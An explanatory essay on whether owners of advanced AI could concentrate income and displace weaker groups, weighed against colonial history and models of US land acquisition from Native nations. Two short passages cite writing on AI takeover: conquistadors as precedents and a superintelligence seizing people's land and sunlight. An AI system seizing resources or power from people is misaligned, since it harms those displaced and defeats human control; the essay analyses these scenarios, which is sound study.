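# Advanced AI, concentrated economic power and the displacement of technologically weaker groups

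## What is the argument, and what does a reader need to know to judge it?

Some economists and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that the owners of advanced AI could come to hold most of the world's income and resources, and that everyone else could then lose their land, livelihoods or independence. They point to the many societies that lost these things after meeting others with better ships, weapons, machines or organisation. The argument draws on growth economics, the history of colonisation and the study of AI risk.

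AI owners are the people, companies and states that own frontier AI systems (the most capable ones at a given time) and the computing hardware they run on. A group is technologically weaker if it is behind in particular capabilities at a particular time, which is not a judgment of a people's worth. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people are paid for. Full automation means that AI and robots can do all work, physical as well as cognitive, at least as well as people.

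### The five steps

1. AI gives its owners a large and lasting productive lead. They produce much more than others can from the same resources, and the others do not catch up by buying, copying or stealing the technology. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, describes one route to such a lead. A developer automates AI research itself, its systems design better systems, and it pulls away from rivals who begin the same process too late.

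2. The lead brings AI owners most income and most new capital. Money that used to go out in wages stays with whoever owns the machines, and the owners spend it on more chips, power stations and robots.

3. AI owners stop needing other people's work. Rulers and employers have so far depended on large numbers of people to farm, build, fight and pay taxes, and so had a selfish reason to keep them healthy and educated. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) likens the loss of that reason to the position of states rich in natural resources, which can neglect their citizens because the revenue comes from elsewhere.

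4. Other people still hold land, energy and minerals that AI owners could use more profitably. A hillside that feeds a village might earn far more under solar panels that power a data centre.

5. Neither cost, law nor conscience stops the transfer. Buying or seizing the hillside costs less than it brings in, property rights and votes fail to protect the villagers, and the buyers do not care enough about them to hold back.

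The full conclusion requires every step, and the outcome differs greatly depending on which one fails. If the technology spreads quickly, nobody keeps a lead for long. If AI owners get most of the income but have no use for other people's land, inequality is extreme but the poor stay on their land. If AI owners do want the land and the law still protects property rights, the villagers may become rich landlords.

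A reader who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole chain a chance of about 17%, or 59% if each step gets 90%. The assumption about earlier steps matters most at the end of the chain. Courts and parliaments protect property today, but 80,000 Hours points out that no company now earns as much as 1% of world output. Their record is weaker evidence of how well they would protect property against a company that earned half of world output.

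### Owners, countries and machines

Writers on this subject often treat three gaps as one: the gap between owners and non-owners of AI within a country, the gap between leading and lagging countries, and the gap between AI systems and humans.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) focuses mainly on AI owners and everyone else. He sees "Humans vs Humans" as the pressing problem. He considers colonialism's cultural devastation of indigenous societies the closest precedent for the worst case, which he presents as a tail risk, meaning unlikely but extreme. Within a single country, people who own no AI still share a government with those who do, and can vote, sue and tax, at least while those institutions work.

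Countries have no common parliament or tax office. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, the US Council of Economic Advisers (2026) asks whether AI could cause another Great Divergence, the period when industrialising nations pulled ahead of the rest of the world. The Council largely leaves out AGI, so its analysis applies to a milder case than the one the five steps describe.

A person can be on the strong side of one gap and the weak side of the other. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of the sultan of Oman, who could buy into the private AI company xAI, while an American could not do so directly through an ordinary retirement account. Americans as a whole might gain a great deal relative to other nations while many of them own almost nothing that AI makes more valuable.

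The displacement argument is about these two gaps between groups of people. The relation between AI systems and humans is a separate subject, relevant here only because some of the argument's reasoning first appeared in discussions of it. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used the conquests of two Spaniards in the Americas and a Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean as precedents for a takeover by AI, but warned that he was no historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) argued that a superintelligence could gain more by taking people's land and sunlight than by trading with them. He compared this with Europeans' dealings with Native Americans, whose labour "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on".

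That comparison of profits applies to any stronger party, human or not. Yudkowsky also assumes that the stronger party has no interest in the weaker one's survival. This is a much bigger assumption about human owners, who have relatives, neighbours and reputations among the people they might displace.

### The economics on one farm

A farm can illustrate most of the economic terms. Suppose an owner has fields, a barn and five tractors, and hires five workers to drive the tractors. After paying for seed and fuel, the farm earns $100,000 a year. The workers get $60,000 in wages and the owner keeps $40,000. Of that $40,000, $25,000 is the return on the tractors and the barn, and $15,000 is the rent she could get for the bare fields if someone else farmed them.

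The workers' effort is labour, and the labour share of income is 60%. Capital is everything else that helps produce the harvest, so the capital share is 40%. Economists call the $15,000 from the fields rent, meaning income from owning something whose supply is fixed. A higher price leads factories to make more tractors, but it does not create more land.

Historically, between 20% and 40% of total income in developed economies has gone to capital, according to Trammell and Patel. Only about 5% of world income goes to natural resources, not counting urban land.

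Now the owner buys five more tractors, but there are still only five drivers, so the new machines are useful mainly as spares. Other farmers have bought tractors too, and they all bid against one another for drivers. Say the farm's income rises slightly to $105,000 and its wage bill rises to $72,000. The owner has twice as many tractors but takes home $33,000, less than she did with five, and the capital share has fallen to 31%. Tractors and drivers are gross complements here, meaning that adding more of one lowers its share of income. Trammell and Patel hold that capital and labour have generally behaved this way, which is why the rich could not take an ever larger share of income merely by saving more.

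Then self-driving tractors come on the market. Because they need no drivers, ten can work twice as much land as five, and each one the owner adds raises the share of income that goes to machines. Machines and workers have become gross substitutes. Under full automation, this happens in every trade at once, so machines also repair and build the tractors, keep the accounts and sell the grain. Trammell and Patel add that capital must be abundant. They also note that people might still work in such an economy and might even earn very high wages.

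Workers' share of income can fall while their pay rises. If the farm's income grew to $10 million and the workers received $200,000 of it, their share would drop from 60% to 2%, but their pay would more than triple. So a forecast that AI owners will receive nearly all income does not by itself imply that other people will be poor, let alone that they will lose their homes.

Land connects the two. An owner who can buy as many self-driving tractors as she likes will eventually run short of fields. Her neighbour farms by hand and makes $5,000 a year from a field that could make $50,000 with her machines. She could offer him $20,000 a year for it, and both would be better off, provided that a court will enforce his title, he is free to refuse, and he can find somewhere else to live on $20,000 a year. The last condition may be the hardest to meet if AI owners are bidding for all the other land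 as well.

### Displacement and absorption

A group is displaced when it loses its land, livelihood or population to another group. In the farm example, the neighbour sells up or a bailiff evicts him, and machines work his field. A group is absorbed when it becomes part of another group and loses its separate economy, institutions or identity. In this case, the neighbour keeps his house and may live better than before. But his farm now depends on the big estate's machines and credit and follows its rules, and he couldn't return to his old way of farming even if he wanted to.

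Carvalho gives a historical example that is closer to absorption, the samurai of Japan after the Meiji restoration of 1868. Conscripted peasants with modern rifles and artillery could defeat the best swordsmen in the world, and the samurai's rank, traditions and beliefs were about to disappear without anyone having to drive the samurai out of Japan. In Carvalho's scenario for AI, industries such as energy and logistics pass into a parallel economy run by AI companies, mainly in the United States and China. A third country could keep its borders and population but lose control of its economy.

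Evidence about one process can therefore be misleading about the other. Acreage, head counts and employment figures would show displacement, but they might not show absorption even when it was far advanced. Detecting absorption requires looking at who owns the firms and who sets the rules. People will also disagree about how bad absorption is, particularly where it makes the absorbed group richer, whereas few would be indifferent to a group losing its land without compensation.

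### What AI can do in late 2026

In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among the leading models and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Fable 5.2 can work for days on loosely defined engineering problems and direct hundreds of other AI agents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing before its release, Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal mathematics in 30 hours.

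The Remote Labor Index is a closer guide to whether AI owners could do without other people's work. It tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements and jewellery design. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page values the projects at more than $140,000. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best score was 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025 in *Remote Labor Index*. By mid-2026 it was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The latest score is 41.3%, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports for that model at high effort.

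Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported in September that OpenAI thought the model likely marked the start of AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". GPT-6 Astra scores 20.8% on the index, so it is well short of completing most of these projects and even further from doing all paid cognitive work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so an AI could do them all and still be unable to take over a digital profession from end to end. The index also leaves out physical work, which AI owners would need machines to do before they could do without other people altogether.

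## What happened to societies that met technologically stronger ones?

Before the Second World War, colonies, dependencies and dominions covered two-fifths of the world's land and held a third of its people, according to Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein's *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (2012). Europeans had earlier colonised another third of the land, which had since become independent, in many cases under the colonists' descendants. Most societies that met European ships and guns lost their independence for a time, but what happened to their people varied much more.

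The outcomes fall into five kinds. In population replacement, newcomers take the place of nearly all the earlier inhabitants. In population collapse, most of the earlier inhabitants die and the survivors live under the newcomers. Under foreign rule, the population remains but loses its own government. Under economic subordination, a state keeps its government but loses control of its trade and courts. Some states stayed independent through defensive modernisation, adopting a stronger state's weapons, industry and institutions. Replacement and collapse are forms of displacement, while foreign rule and subordination are closer to absorption. Many societies went through more than one of these outcomes.

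### Population replacement

The oldest evidence comes from DNA in prehistoric skeletons. Geneticists compare people buried in a region before and after its culture changed, and estimate how much of the later group's ancestry comes from the earlier one. In Britain, the culture changed in the last centuries of the third millennium BC, when people whom archaeologists name after their beaker-shaped pots arrived. *The Beaker Complex in Britain and Europe* estimates that these newcomers replaced 93% of the gene pool. Their closest known relatives lived around the lower Rhine, and the DNA shows that women migrated as well as men.

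A turnover that large can happen without a massacre. Suppose newcomers start as 10% of the population, the two groups never intermarry, and the newcomers' growth rate is one percentage point a year higher. The ratio of newcomers to earlier inhabitants has to rise from 1:9 to 93:7, a factor of about 120, which takes about 480 years at 1% a year. Better food or an epidemic that hit one group harder could produce this difference in growth rates. The technological gap was also modest. The Beaker people brought metalworking to Britain, but the farmers they replaced had built much of Stonehenge.

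Newcomers replaced Denmark's population twice. In *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (2024), the geneticist Morten Allentoft and colleagues studied skeletons spanning 7,300 years, along with ancient pollen and chemical traces of diet and movement. Hunter-gatherers lived in Denmark until about 5,900 years ago, when farmers with Anatolian ancestry replaced them quickly and with little mixing. About a thousand years later, people with ancestry from the eastern steppe replaced the farmers just as fast. The newcomers burned forests to make room for fields with new types of grain, according to ScienceNews.dk's *100 ancient skeletons reveal dramatic turnover of Denmark's population*.

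Farming feeds far more people per square kilometre than hunting and gathering, so farmers could outnumber their neighbours without better weapons. This is probably the clearest prehistoric case of a more productive group displacing a less productive one. The farmers later disappeared too, so their lead gave them no lasting security.

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, are a much more recent case. They followed a law, attributed to an ancestor named Nunuku, that forbade killing. In late 1835 about 900 Māori arrived on a European ship with guns, having left their homelands after years of war. The Moriori, who numbered around 1,700, met in council and decided to keep Nunuku's law. The Māori killed more than 200 of them and enslaved the rest, many of whom died of disease and ill-treatment. Only 101 Moriori were alive in 1862, though their descendants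 still live in New Zealand.

The two peoples had common ancestors a few centuries earlier, and the invaders had bought their guns from European traders. A group can therefore gain a decisive lead over its neighbours by getting access to someone else's technology a little sooner.

### Population collapse in the Americas

The largest known collapse followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas in 1492. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) collects 119 published estimates of the earlier population in seven regions and adds them up in every possible combination. The central figure is 60.5 million, and half of the combinations lie between 44.8 and 78.2 million. The paper estimates that the population was 90% smaller a century later. The researchers put the death toll at 56 million, around 10% of everyone alive at the time, in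 *European colonisation of the Americas might have caused global cooling* (World Economic Forum, 2019).

These totals are uncertain because nobody counted the population before it began to die. Epidemics often spread ahead of the explorers, and Mexico's first comprehensive census was in 1568, almost 50 years after Europeans arrived there. Estimates run from under 3 million to over 52 million for Mexico, and from 60,000 to 8 million for the island of Hispaniola, although many of the scholars estimating Hispaniola's population worked from the same friar's report. Koch and colleagues used all the estimates without judging their quality, so their range mostly reflects disagreement among scholars. Earlier totals for the whole hemisphere include 40 million and 112 million, and even the lower one implies tens of millions of deaths.

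Smallpox, measles, influenza and bubonic plague caused most of the deaths, because people who had never been exposed to these diseases had no antibodies. Koch and colleagues treat epidemics as the main cause and add war, enslavement and the hunger that followed when communities fell apart. The deaths are hard to divide among these causes, because people driven off their fields by soldiers or forced to work in mines were more likely to die of an infection.

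The Americas are therefore a poor measure of what better technology does by itself. Europeans took the same ships, steel and guns to the coasts of Africa and Asia, where people had long lived with many of the same diseases as Europeans. In tropical Africa, Europeans were the more vulnerable group. Malaria and yellow fever killed them, and they did not see much of the interior until centuries after the conquest of Mexico.

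The collapse also emptied a great deal of land well before any settler wanted it. Koch and colleagues estimate that survivors abandoned about 56 million hectares of fields, roughly the area of France, and that forest and scrub grew back over them. They calculate that this regrowth, together with land-use change elsewhere and climate feedbacks, accounts for 47% to 67% of a fall in atmospheric carbon dioxide recorded in Antarctic ice from the period.

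### Foreign rule in India

The East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army, won control of Bengal after a battle in 1757. A century later, British officials or Indian princes under British supervision governed almost the whole subcontinent. Famines under British rule killed millions, but settlers never replaced the Indian population. In 1901 fewer than 200,000 Europeans lived among nearly 300 million Indians, whose taxes and soldiers sustained the colonial government.

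Under British rule, India also lost its position as one of the world's main manufacturers. *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2004) estimates that its share of world industrial output fell from about 25% in 1750 to 2% in 1900. Early in the 18th century, Indian weavers sold cloth all over the world. By the mid-19th century, they had lost all of their export market and much of their home market.

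Historians disagree about why India's textile industry declined. In an older nationalist account, the cause was British policy, which taxed Indian cloth heavily in Britain while letting British cloth into India almost freely. Clingingsmith and Williamson argue that the break-up of the Mughal empire in the 18th century hurt farming and made grain more expensive, so weavers needed higher wages to eat and their cloth became less competitive. In the 19th century, they argue, British machines pushed down the price of cloth everywhere, and Indian hand-weavers could not match it.

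The size of the loss is also disputed. A country's share of world output falls whenever other countries grow faster, even if it produces as much as before. *India and the great divergence* (Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta) finds that Indian industrial output shrank only slightly in the first three decades of the 19th century. It also finds that India's relative decline began well before British rule. Indian income per head fell through the 17th and 18th centuries and then levelled off. It was over 60% of the British level in 1600 and less than 15% in 1871.

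Whether colonial rule made Indians poorer depends on what would have happened without it. Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay (2025) try three comparisons in *Colonial Persistence*. British rule seems to have had a modest effect on India's growth if the comparison is with China, where foreign control came later and was lighter. The effect looks harmful if the comparison is with Thailand, which no European power colonised. It looks beneficial if the comparison is with a continuation of India's own trend before 1750, because that trend was downward. They suspect that no comparison can settle the question.

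There is less doubt about what happened to the weavers. They lost their livelihood to machines thousands of miles away, but most kept their homes and villages, so population counts would not have shown the loss.

### Economic subordination in China

Britain defeated Qing China in the First Opium War, in which British steamships went up rivers that Chinese forts and junks could not defend. The Qing kept their emperor, their officials and most of their territory. But for most of a century after 1842, China could not set its own tariffs or try most foreigners in its own courts. The Treaty of Nanjing gave Britain Hong Kong Island and 21 million silver dollars and opened five ports to British merchants. Later agreements held import duties to about 5% and placed foreigners under the law of their own consuls. Most-favoured-nation clauses in these agreements, which the Chinese called the unequal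 treaties, gave each power any privilege that another won.

Foreigners ran the Chinese customs service. Robert Hart, an Irishman employed by the Chinese government, headed it from 1863 to 1911 and collected duties honestly and efficiently. A growing share of the revenue went to foreign creditors. After Japan defeated China in 1895, it took Taiwan, 200 million taels of silver and the right to open factories in the treaty ports. China regained control of its tariffs around 1930, and Britain and the United States gave up their legal privileges only in 1943.

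No foreign power annexed all of China, though Russia took a huge area in the thinly populated north-east in 1858 and 1860. Governing several hundred million people would have cost a great deal, each power had reasons to keep the others from trying, and the treaties already gave foreign merchants much of what they wanted.

China was close to Western Europe in technology in 1500 and fell behind later, mainly because Europe industrialised first. Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010), in *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*, scored countries from 0 to 1 on the technologies they used in 1500, before European contact could affect them. China scored 0.88 and Western Europe 0.94, while the average in the Americas was 0.14.

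### Independence through defensive modernisation

Japan modernised after foreign powers had forced it to make concessions. American warships forced it to open its ports in 1854, and treaties in 1858 imposed low tariffs and foreign consular courts, much like those imposed on China. After 1868 the new Meiji government abolished the feudal domains, drafted peasants into a national army, replaced payments in rice with a money tax on land, and hired foreign engineers and teachers. It built railways, shipyards and arsenals. The foreign courts closed in 1899, and Japan recovered control of its tariffs in 1911. By then it had beaten China and Russia and annexed Korea.

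The Crimean War and then the American Civil War helped Japan by keeping the Western powers busy when it was weakest. China was also a much more valuable target. Japan already had a literate population and a national market, which a government cannot acquire from abroad in a decade.

Siam, now Thailand, gave up more. A treaty with Britain in 1855 capped its import duties at 3% and exempted British subjects from its courts. King Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, replaced hereditary local rulers with salaried officials, built railways and telegraph lines, introduced conscription and abolished slavery. Siam still could not match a European navy. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way past its forts to Bangkok, and Siam surrendered its claims east of the Mekong. By 1909 it had ceded more land to France and Britain. Its heartland stayed independent largely because it lay between British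 Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 the two empires agreed to keep their troops out of the central river valley.

Ethiopia adopted mainly military technology. The emperor Menelik II bought large numbers of rifles and artillery pieces from French, Russian and even Italian suppliers, and in March 1896 his army of about 100,000 destroyed an Italian force of under 20,000 at Adwa. Menelik let Italy keep Eritrea. He also had some luck, since Italy was the weakest of the colonial powers, and France and Russia were glad to see it fail. Buying weapons delayed conquest by about 40 years, but Ethiopia developed little industry in that time. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, and occupied the country until 1941.

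Each of these states already had a ruler who could raise taxes and troops and whom foreigners accepted as a party to treaties, and each had rival empires to play off against one another. Other rulers tried much the same thing and failed. Egypt's rulers built factories, railways and a modern army, partly with European loans, but the state went bankrupt in 1876 and Britain occupied it in 1882. The Merina kingdom in Madagascar had mission schools and an army with European training, but France annexed it in 1896, the year of the battle of Adwa. Modernisation may have improved a state's chances, but its effect is easy to overestimate because the successes are easier to remember.

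### Which countries became colonies?

Ertan and colleagues looked for general patterns across 111 non-European countries, which hold about 95% of the world's population outside Europe. Western European powers colonised 92 of them. The economists measured each country's development before the colonial era by its technology in 1500, how far a local state governed it between AD 1 and 1500, and how long ago people there took up farming.

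| Average for each group of countries | Colonised before 1842 | Colonised in 1842 or later | Never colonised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology in 1500 (0 to 1) | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| History of statehood (0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Centuries since the start of farming | 31 | 41 | 70 |

Geography might explain some of these differences, since a long voyage protected a country whatever its technology. Ertan and colleagues compared countries holding constant their distance from Europe by sea and land, their latitude and their suitability for malaria. They found that going from the bottom to the top of the technology scale reduces the odds of colonisation by about 89%. A country with an 83% chance of being colonised at the bottom of the scale would have about a 35% chance at the top. This estimate is imprecise and meets only the weakest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance.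 The result for farming is firmer, with an extra thousand years of it reducing the odds by about 30%.

A country's location mattered at least as much. The three measures of early development alone have a pseudo R², a rough measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, of 0.25, compared with 0.51 for location and disease and 0.56 for everything together.

More advanced technology also delayed colonisation. Among the 92 colonised countries, one that would have been colonised in 1600 at the bottom of the technology scale would have been colonised in about 1822 at the top. Malaria delayed colonisation too, but did not clearly prevent it. However, much of the effect of early development on timing comes from comparing the Americas and Oceania with Africa and Asia. Within Africa and Asia, the three measures explain only 6.8% of the variation in colonisation dates.

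The published version, Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman's *Who was colonized and when?* (2016), confirms the link with early development. It also finds that the results for distance, disease and latitude depend more on which countries are in the sample.

### Does technology in 1500 predict income today?

Comin and colleagues asked how long a technological lead lasts. Their index of technology in 1500 gives equal weight to agriculture, transport, the military, industry and communications. They checked, for example, whether people in each territory used ploughs, ocean-going ships, muskets, steel and paper. They compared the scores with income per head in 2002 in 111 countries.

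Across places, technology in 1500 explains 18% of the variation in income today. Moving from the top of the technology index to the bottom is associated with about one-fifth the income. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand weaken the relationship because they scored very low in 1500 and are now among the richest countries.

Most people in those four countries today have ancestors who lived elsewhere in 1500. Comin and colleagues therefore recalculated each country's score based on where its present population's ancestors lived. The United States' score, for instance, then mostly reflects Europe. With this change, the index explains 50% of the variation, and the gap between top and bottom grows to a factor of 26. That gap shrinks to between 6 and 13 once they account for access to the sea and either latitude or a tropical climate.

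The difference between 18% and 50% matters for displacement because a country can grow rich while the original inhabitants of its land gain almost nothing. Ertan and colleagues find that early colonisation is associated with higher incomes today, through European settlement and better institutions, but they note that the benefits may have gone mainly to the colonisers' descendants and other settlers.

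### What the numbers and the famous conquests leave out

Comin and colleagues warn that a link between past technology and modern income does not prove that one caused the other. Good soil or a long history of stable government could have produced both. They also doubt that the pattern will hold in future. In 1500 countries differed in whether they used a technology at all, whereas today nearly every country has phones and tractors and they differ in how many they have.

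Modern countries are an awkward unit for this kind of test. Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua all have 1524 as their date of colonisation because the same wave of Spanish conquest reached all three. Counting them as three independent cases makes a regression's results look more certain than they are. Fenske and colleagues list this among the standard criticisms of such research, along with poor data and the habit of comparing 1500 with the present without tracing what happened in between. Using modern countries also hides the peoples within them, such as the Moriori, who appear in the data only as part of New Zealand, a rich country.

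Sorting countries into colonised and never colonised hides much of what happened to them. Japan and China both count as never colonised, although Japan controlled its own modernisation while China could not set its own tariffs. Korea also counts as never colonised, despite 35 years of Japanese rule, because the study covers only colonisation by Western European powers.

Famous conquests also mislead because they leave out the failures. The victories of Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque are famous because small forces won them. Studying such victories can show how a conqueror succeeded, but not how often a force with similar advantages failed. Asian rulers expelled would-be colonisers several times, as when the ruler of Oman drove out the Portuguese in 1650.

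Research by Putterman and Weil, cited by Ertan and colleagues, found that about 80% of the world's people live in countries where at least 90% of the population's ancestry goes back to people who were there in 1500. About 10% live in countries where the large majority of ancestors came from another part of the world. By this measure, large-scale population replacement since 1500 has been the exception, even though most of the world outside Europe was under European rule at some point.

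That count is biased in the opposite direction. It includes Europe, which did the colonising, and gives most weight to places such as India and China, where dense populations survived. It leaves out peoples who died out, because they have no living descendants to count.

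## How did land pass from weaker groups to stronger ones?

The displacement argument ends with a comparison between what land would earn and what it would cost to take. Economists have made the same comparison for the United States, whose government signed hundreds of treaties with Native nations and fought more than a thousand battles and skirmishes against them. The American record is unusually full because officials wrote down prices, boundaries and dates. Land changed hands through war, purchase, debt and court rulings, often in combination.

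### Raid or trade?

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney 1994) treats a dispute over land as a choice between buying and fighting. Each side estimates what it would get from a war and accepts only a bargain that is at least as good.

Suppose some land is worth 100 to settlers and 60 to the tribe that lives on it. The settlers expect to win a war with probability 0.8, and fighting would cost each side 30. War would bring the settlers 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50 on average. They would gain the same amount by buying the land for 50, so that is the most they will pay.

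If both sides agree that a tribe has a 0.2 chance of keeping land worth 60 by fighting, that chance is worth 12 to the tribe, but the war would cost it 30. The tribe would be better off leaving for nothing, so it will accept any payment, and the two sides can settle at any price up to 50.

Now suppose that taxpayers fund an army, so the settlers' cost of fighting falls to zero. They expect 80 from war, so they will pay at most 20 for the land. The tribe still sells, but for less. War replaces the sale only if the two sides also disagree about who would win. If the tribe puts its odds of winning at 0.9, it expects 0.9 × 60 − 30 = 24 from fighting and wants at least that much for the land. Settlers who had to pay for their own war could have met this price, but it is more than settlers with a taxpayer-funded army will pay.

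| Who pays for the settlers' war | Tribe's estimate of its own odds | Most the settlers will pay | Least the tribe will take | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | 0.2 | 50 | Almost nothing | Sale |
| Taxpayers | 0.2 | 20 | Almost nothing | Cheaper sale |
| Settlers | 0.9 | 50 | 24 | Sale |
| Taxpayers | 0.9 | 20 | 24 | War |

If both sides agree on the odds of winning a war and the land is worth more to the settlers, they can always find a price that both prefer to fighting. Suppose the land is worth 100 to the settlers and 60 to the tribe, and the settlers have an 80% chance of winning. The settlers will pay up to 20 plus their costs of war, and the tribe will accept as little as 12 minus its costs of war. In this model, war requires a mistake about the odds or a bargain that one side cannot enforce. Both were common on the American frontier. Some tribes had no leader who could hold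 every warrior to a treaty, and the US government often failed to keep settlers off land it had promised to leave alone.

The model also shows why a signed treaty is weak evidence of consent. Without the threat of war, the tribe in the example would not sell for less than 60. Every price in the table is lower, so even a peaceful sale leaves the tribe worse off than if the settlers had never come.

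### Treaties and battles

In each decade from 1790 to 1840, treaties between the United States and Native nations far outnumbered battles. In the next three decades battles outnumbered treaties, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaty-making stopped. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes this summary of Anderson and McChesney's counts by the journalist John Tierney.

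Their explanation is the standing army, which grew during the Mexican War of the 1840s and again during the Civil War. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or call out a local militia. A professional army moved the cost to taxpayers, and its officers could win promotion by fighting. Anderson's 1995 book estimates that the Mexican War added almost 11 battles a year and the Civil War about 25, according to a review by the historian Birzer (2017), *Terry Anderson's Sovereign Nations or Reservations*.

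The timing fits an effect of the army, but several other things changed in the same years. Prospectors found gold in California, railway companies wanted routes across the Plains, and settlers reached nations that hunted over large territories and were harder to bargain with. The army also shrank for about a decade after 1867, though some of its best-known campaigns came after that year. A regression that compares the years before and after a war cannot easily separate the army's effect from these changes.

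Another reason treaty-making ended was that the House of Representatives resented having to pay for agreements that the Senate ratified without it. In 1871 Congress barred new treaties with Native nations, but the government kept acquiring land by statute and presidential order. A count of treaties does not include those acquisitions.

The number of treaties is uncertain. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs found that an official total of 645 had counted many treaties more than once because it was based on a list arranged by tribe. A recount gave 370, of which 71 date from 1831 to 1837, when the government was pressing eastern nations to move beyond the Mississippi.

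The Treaty of New Echota of 1835 counts as a trade in a tally of raids and trades, but the small group of Cherokee who signed it had no authority from their nation. The army then marched the Cherokee to what is now Oklahoma, and thousands died.

Counts of battles are also incomplete. The military historian Wooster writes in *Military-Indian Conflict* that the army took part in more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes with Native Americans by 1900, and that fights involving civilian volunteers and state forces caused thousands more casualties. Leaving out those fights would make the early decades look more peaceful than they were, because militias did more of the fighting then.

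### How the stronger side lowered the price

The legal scholar Kades accepts in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* that the United States took little land by direct force, but he calls the choice between raid and trade a false dichotomy. American negotiators combined purchases with bribes, fraud and threats, and turned to harsher methods when milder ones failed. In 1786 they threatened the Shawnee with war, although the Secretary of War later admitted that the country could not have fought one.

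Kades argues that settlers bought land because war would have taken more money and lives. King Philip's War in the 1670s killed one in twelve of Plymouth Colony's adult men, even though the colonists won. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that purchase would cost less than war and avoid bloodshed. This explanation fits the eastern states better than some later events. Territorial and state governments in the West paid bounties for Native scalps, which is hard to see as merely an inexpensive way to acquire land.

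Settlement also lowered the price of land. Settlers brought disease, cleared forests and killed the game their neighbours lived on. In the illustration, suppose the loss of game cuts the land's value to the tribe from 60 to 20. Even if the tribe still puts its odds of winning at 0.9, war would now bring it 0.9 × 20 − 30 = −12. It would then accept any offer, so the settlers could get the land for almost nothing without fighting.

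*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models this kind of pressure as a game. The settlers first choose how much violence to use, including threats and the disruption of food supplies, and the Indigenous group then chooses how strongly to resist. Next, the settlers make an offer for the land, and if the group rejects it, war follows. Even when the game ends in a sale, the settlers use violence beforehand to lower the payment. Outside support that makes resistance easier reduces the violence and raises the payment.

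A model can show that coercion would be profitable, but not how much of it took place. The treaties provide some evidence. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested how military strength affected treaty terms and concluded that the United States used its military superiority to reduce the price of land.

The economic historians Carlos, Feir and Redish examined when Native nations' land in each present-day county passed to the United States between 1790 and 1871. Even a thin settler population in a neighbouring county made a transfer more likely. The language of the agreements became harsher over the century, according to an index by the political scientist Arthur Spirling that they cite. If the sellers' property rights had been secure, greater demand for land should have strengthened their position.

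### A single legal buyer

In the 1770s two land companies bought large tracts in what are now Illinois and Indiana directly from the tribes there. William McIntosh later bought land from the US government, supposedly within the same area. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for McIntosh. It held that Native nations could keep occupying their land but that only the government could acquire it from them, so American courts would not recognize the companies' deeds.

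Colonial governments had banned private purchases long before this. Kades explains the advantage to settlers with an example of two buyers and two plots. Each buyer can resell land for $3 an acre. If they agree not to compete, each gets one plot for 2 cents an acre and makes $2.98 an acre. If they bid against each other, the price rises to $1 an acre and the profit falls to $2. Each is tempted to break the agreement, because a buyer who bids while the other holds back can get both plots. A ban on private purchases prevents this bidding by leaving only one legal buyer.

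These prices are loosely based on real ones. Tribes typically received about 2 cents an acre or less, while the government at one time charged settlers at least $2. The government also had to pay for surveys, administration and wars, so the gap was not all profit. But when the Miami asked in 1809 for the price Americans charged one another, the territorial governor, William Henry Harrison, answered with a veiled threat to end the talks.

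A tribe with an undisputed claim to land was its only seller, which gave the tribe some bargaining power. Harrison responded by making sellers compete. In 1804 he wanted land in south-western Indiana that both the Delaware and the Piankashaw claimed. He got the Delaware to agree first, and the Piankashaw followed within two weeks, afraid of losing the payments altogether.

An article from the Independent Institute notes that the rule protected Native nations from land companies that might have defrauded them, but also denied them competing offers. Kades points out that the government could have provided the same protection by auctioning land on the tribes' behalf and giving them the proceeds. But the court's opinion does not mention keeping prices down, so his case rests more on the rule's effects than on the judges' stated reasons.

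The right of occupancy also became weaker. In 1835 the Supreme Court called it "as sacred as the fee simple of the whites" (fee simple means full ownership), but in 1955 it held that unrecognised occupancy was not a property right, as the legal scholar Singer notes.

### Debt

Trade debts gave the buyer another way to press for land. In 1803 President Thomas Jefferson wrote to Harrison that the government would be glad to see influential Native Americans run up debts at its trading posts, because people who could not repay them would become willing to give up land.

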